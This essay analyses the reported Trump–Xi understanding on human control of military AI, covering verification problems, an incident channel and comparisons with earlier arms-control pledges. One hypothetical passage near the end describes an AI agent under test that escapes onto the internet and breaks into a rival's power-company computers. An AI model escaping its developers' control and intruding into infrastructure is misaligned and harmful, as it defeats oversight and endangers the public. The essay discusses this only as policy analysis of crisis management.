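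## Rules on conduct and the Trump–Xi understanding on human control

A published software patch is useful evidence because a rival can see it without entering anyone's data centre. Conduct rules, which limit what states do rather than what they build, also depend on evidence that rivals can see from outside. In November 2026 American officials described an agreement between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, that sounded like a conduct rule for military AI.

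### What the two presidents agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways that differ slightly in meaning.

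| What Bessent said | What it would mean if taken literally |
|---|---|
| Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes | No AI could act alone, even to shoot down an incoming missile |
| AI should not be autonomous for major military actions | AI could act alone in minor ones |
| No major operation should start without a human being involved | A person has to launch the operation, but AI could then choose every target |

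The first version can't be what the two governments intend. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, because sailors can't react fast enough, and no navy is likely to switch them off. The third version would permit almost anything once an officer had given the order to begin.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. "Human control" could mean that a general approves each air strike, or only that AI systems don't escape from their developers. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer Chinese-language account, adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy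 as areas for closer cooperation.

Trump gave another account of the outcome, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported that he opposed global rules. He could oppose global rules and still agree to rules with China, but joint safety rules would be a much bigger undertaking than a promise about military decisions.

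Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It is unclear which actions are "major", whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count, and whether being "involved" means approving each strike or just being able to stop one. The precedent, a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, at least concerned a single, recognizable decision. If State A's drones killed State B's soldiers without anyone's approval, the two governments would first have to argue about what they had promised, whereas the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar started from a signed treaty.

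### The September dialogue and incident channel

Two months earlier, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries had agreed on more practical steps. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

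The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level and military contacts as an effort to keep the relationship stable. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

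Bessent expected that by November the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither the dialogue nor the channel.

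The channel's usefulness will depend on the threshold for an alert. If each government decides for itself which incidents are serious, each will hear only about those the other chooses to report.

### What State B could see

Suppose A declares that an officer approves every strike its model recommends. B wants to know whether this is true.

Before a war, B can read A's published doctrine and watch its exercises. A might also invite B's officers to a command post and show them the screen on which a person approves each strike. The visit would prove that A's system can include a human, but not that it will in wartime. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could update its software after inspectors leave, which is far quicker than building another missile. They discuss, as one remedy, a device that would alert inspectors to any change in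 the software, but add that a routine update just before a conflict could then look like a breach and increase tensions.

A could instead build the approval step into read-only hardware, which would be harder to change, but its armed forces would have a good reason to refuse. A drone that needs permission to fire becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link, so commanders will want a way to switch the requirement off.

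During an operation, B can see A's missiles and drones strike but can't tell from the strikes who approved them. The speed of an attack is weak evidence that machines chose the targets, because officers could have approved the whole list days earlier. B could learn more by jamming the drones' links to their operators. If the drones still hunted down moving vehicles, software was probably choosing the targets. Even then, A could reply that an officer had ordered the launch, which would satisfy the third of Bessent's versions.

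Afterwards, B could ask for A's records, but A writes those records itself. An honest log would show that an officer pressed a button, not that the officer gave the decision any thought. The time available for thought is easy to estimate:

*time per decision = number of officers × length of shift ÷ number of decisions*

Four officers who share 1,200 recommendations over a ten-hour shift have two minutes for each. If a better model produces ten times as many recommendations, they have 12 seconds. A would still be complying, because a human would still approve every strike. But the officers could do little except trust the model, so the rule would lose most of its value.

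B could learn more from a defector or a captured drone, but it can't count on getting either. Even Anthropic, which supplied the Pentagon, could not check whether the armed forces were respecting its ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

The understanding also leaves out automated AI research, which B fears most. Such research isn't a military action, so A could run thousands of automated researchers day and night and comply fully. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. AsiaOne also reported that the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

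### Why governments prefer to limit use

Armed forces rarely give up weapons they want. Almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, while some keep nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value, since nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically. Many armed forces expect AI to transform warfare, so they may be reluctant to limit it. Lamberth and Scharre also consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, because the technology is so widely available and has so many civilian uses. They think states could still prohibit some applications, as long as everyone knew which uses the ban covered and could verify that others were complying.

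The November understanding doesn't yet meet either condition. Negotiators could meet the first by writing definitions, and they may be able to start when Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December. The second, verification, is harder. Lamberth and Scharre themselves say an adversary probably couldn't observe limits on AI's role in nuclear command and control.

Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful about machines that operate in public. States could agree on how an armed, uncrewed ship should behave near other vessels, including how it should signal before using force. The rule would apply to the ship's behaviour, whatever software produced it. They suggest building on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Lamberth and Scharre see it as a weakness that one state could change its ships'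 behaviour with a software update, but the other state's sailors would at least notice when a ship came too close.

Rules on use have a poor record once a war begins. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Requiring human approval could become a similar handicap if waiting for an officer's decision loses battles.

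Accidents can also destroy a rule. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A drone with faulty software could start a similar exchange, and its owner would have trouble proving that the attack was an accident.

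Governments keep such rules mostly because they fear retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They conclude that fear of retaliation matters much more than whether an agreement is legally binding. Reciprocity only works if each side can see what the other is doing, so the difficulty of observing compliance weakens the Trump–Xi understanding more than its informality does. If one country suspects that the other's officers have stopped approving strikes, it may drop its own approval step, even if the suspicion is wrong.

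One rule about intended use has lasted so far. A 1995 protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It sets no limit on a laser's power, so armies can keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. But blinding lasers differ from AI that picks targets in two ways: they were never very valuable to armies, and using them would have left many soldiers with the same unusual injury.

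### The pledge against anti-satellite tests

Rules on use are much easier to check when the forbidden act is conspicuous. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. The following April, the United States pledged not to destructively test anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 other countries have since made the same pledge.

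A breach can be detected without inspectors, because infrared satellites can detect the launch, the target disappears from its orbit, and radars in several countries can count the debris. A test that destroys a satellite breaks the pledge whatever the state's motive, even if the state calls it defensive. The anti-satellite talks of the 1970s failed over whether the Space Shuttle was a weapon. The pledge avoids that question because a spacecraft can't violate it without firing a missile at a satellite.

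The drawback of the pledge is that every state keeps its weapons. In 2008 the United States destroyed a failing satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor, and it still has interceptors of that type. A state can also practise without breaking the pledge by aiming at an empty point in space. Being easy to verify also does not guarantee that a rule will attract the states that matter. In December 2022, 155 countries backed a United Nations resolution calling for the pledge, but Russia and China voted against it.

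A rule requiring human approval of military AI is at the other extreme. The table compares four rules by what a rival would see if someone broke them.

| Rule | Evidence of a breach | Harm by the time a rival knows |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests | A launch, a missing satellite and a cloud of debris | Debris that may endanger other spacecraft for years |
| Ships without crews keep a safe distance | Sailors on the other ship see it and can film it | Perhaps none, at worst a collision |
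| A human approves every major strike | Usually none, without an insider or reliable records | The strike has already happened |
| A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Usually none | A nuclear attack |

### When a breach comes too late

Vaynman and Volpe advise managing behaviour because they think rivals can verify each other's AI only through inspections they can't safely accept. If a state won't open its data centres, its rival can at least watch what the state's forces do. The state gives up no secrets, and the rival doesn't have to decide what a general-purpose model is for.

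The cost is that B learns of a breach only after someone has committed it. A conduct rule therefore prevents harm only by deterrence. Roughly, a state gains by breaking the rule if:

*benefit of the breach > chance of exposure × cost of the response*

An anti-satellite test brings little benefit and would almost certainly be exposed, so even diplomatic embarrassment may be enough to deter one. Removing human approval from a targeting system could bring a real advantage in battle with little chance of exposure, so the threatened response would have to be very severe to deter it. An attack that disarmed B would be obvious, but B might have no means left to respond.

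A conduct rule is therefore safest where the victim can survive the first breach and still punish it. If Fearon is right that even very capable AI can't defeat a nuclear-armed state, B could do this after most attacks. But a decisive lead in AI would come from research and training that A did before it attacked anyone, so a rule about attacks would apply only after A had the lead.

### What confidence-building can still do

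The September agreements don't try to solve that problem. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that people shouldn't judge them as arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which makes unintended conflict less likely. She wrote before the Shenzhen meeting, but her description also fits the understanding on human control.

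Such measures are most useful when an accident happens. Suppose an AI agent that A is testing gets onto the internet and breaks into the computers of B's largest power company. B traces the intrusion to one of A's military data centres. Without more information, B's generals could mistake it for the start of an attack. A could promptly call them on the incident channel to explain when the agent escaped, which computers it had reached and how to shut it out.

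B could compare those details with its own records. If they and A's next few warnings were accurate, B would have some reason to believe A in a worse crisis. That trust would be narrow, because B would know that A is honest about accidents but would know nothing about A's secret projects. A could abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate intrusion as a mistake. B should give a warning more weight if it arrives early and contains enough detail to stop the damage.

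A channel nobody has used is less likely to work under pressure. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular talks before an emergency. Regular contact would also let the two sides settle important practical details, such as who answers the call at night and how serious an incident must be to warrant one.

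The plan to share testing methods could have a more lasting effect. A and B currently have no common way to describe what a model can do. If both used the same tests, each could run them privately on its own models, and negotiators who later discussed a capability limit would have a common measure to refer to. Sharing methods carries some risk, because better tests also help developers improve their models.

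The dialogue could also make the promise of human control more specific if each government gave the other a list of the decisions it reserves for people. Neither could verify the other's list, but each could compare it with the other's manuals, training and exercises. To break the promise on a large scale, a government would have to train its forces to fight without the human approvals it had described, and many of its own officers would know about it.
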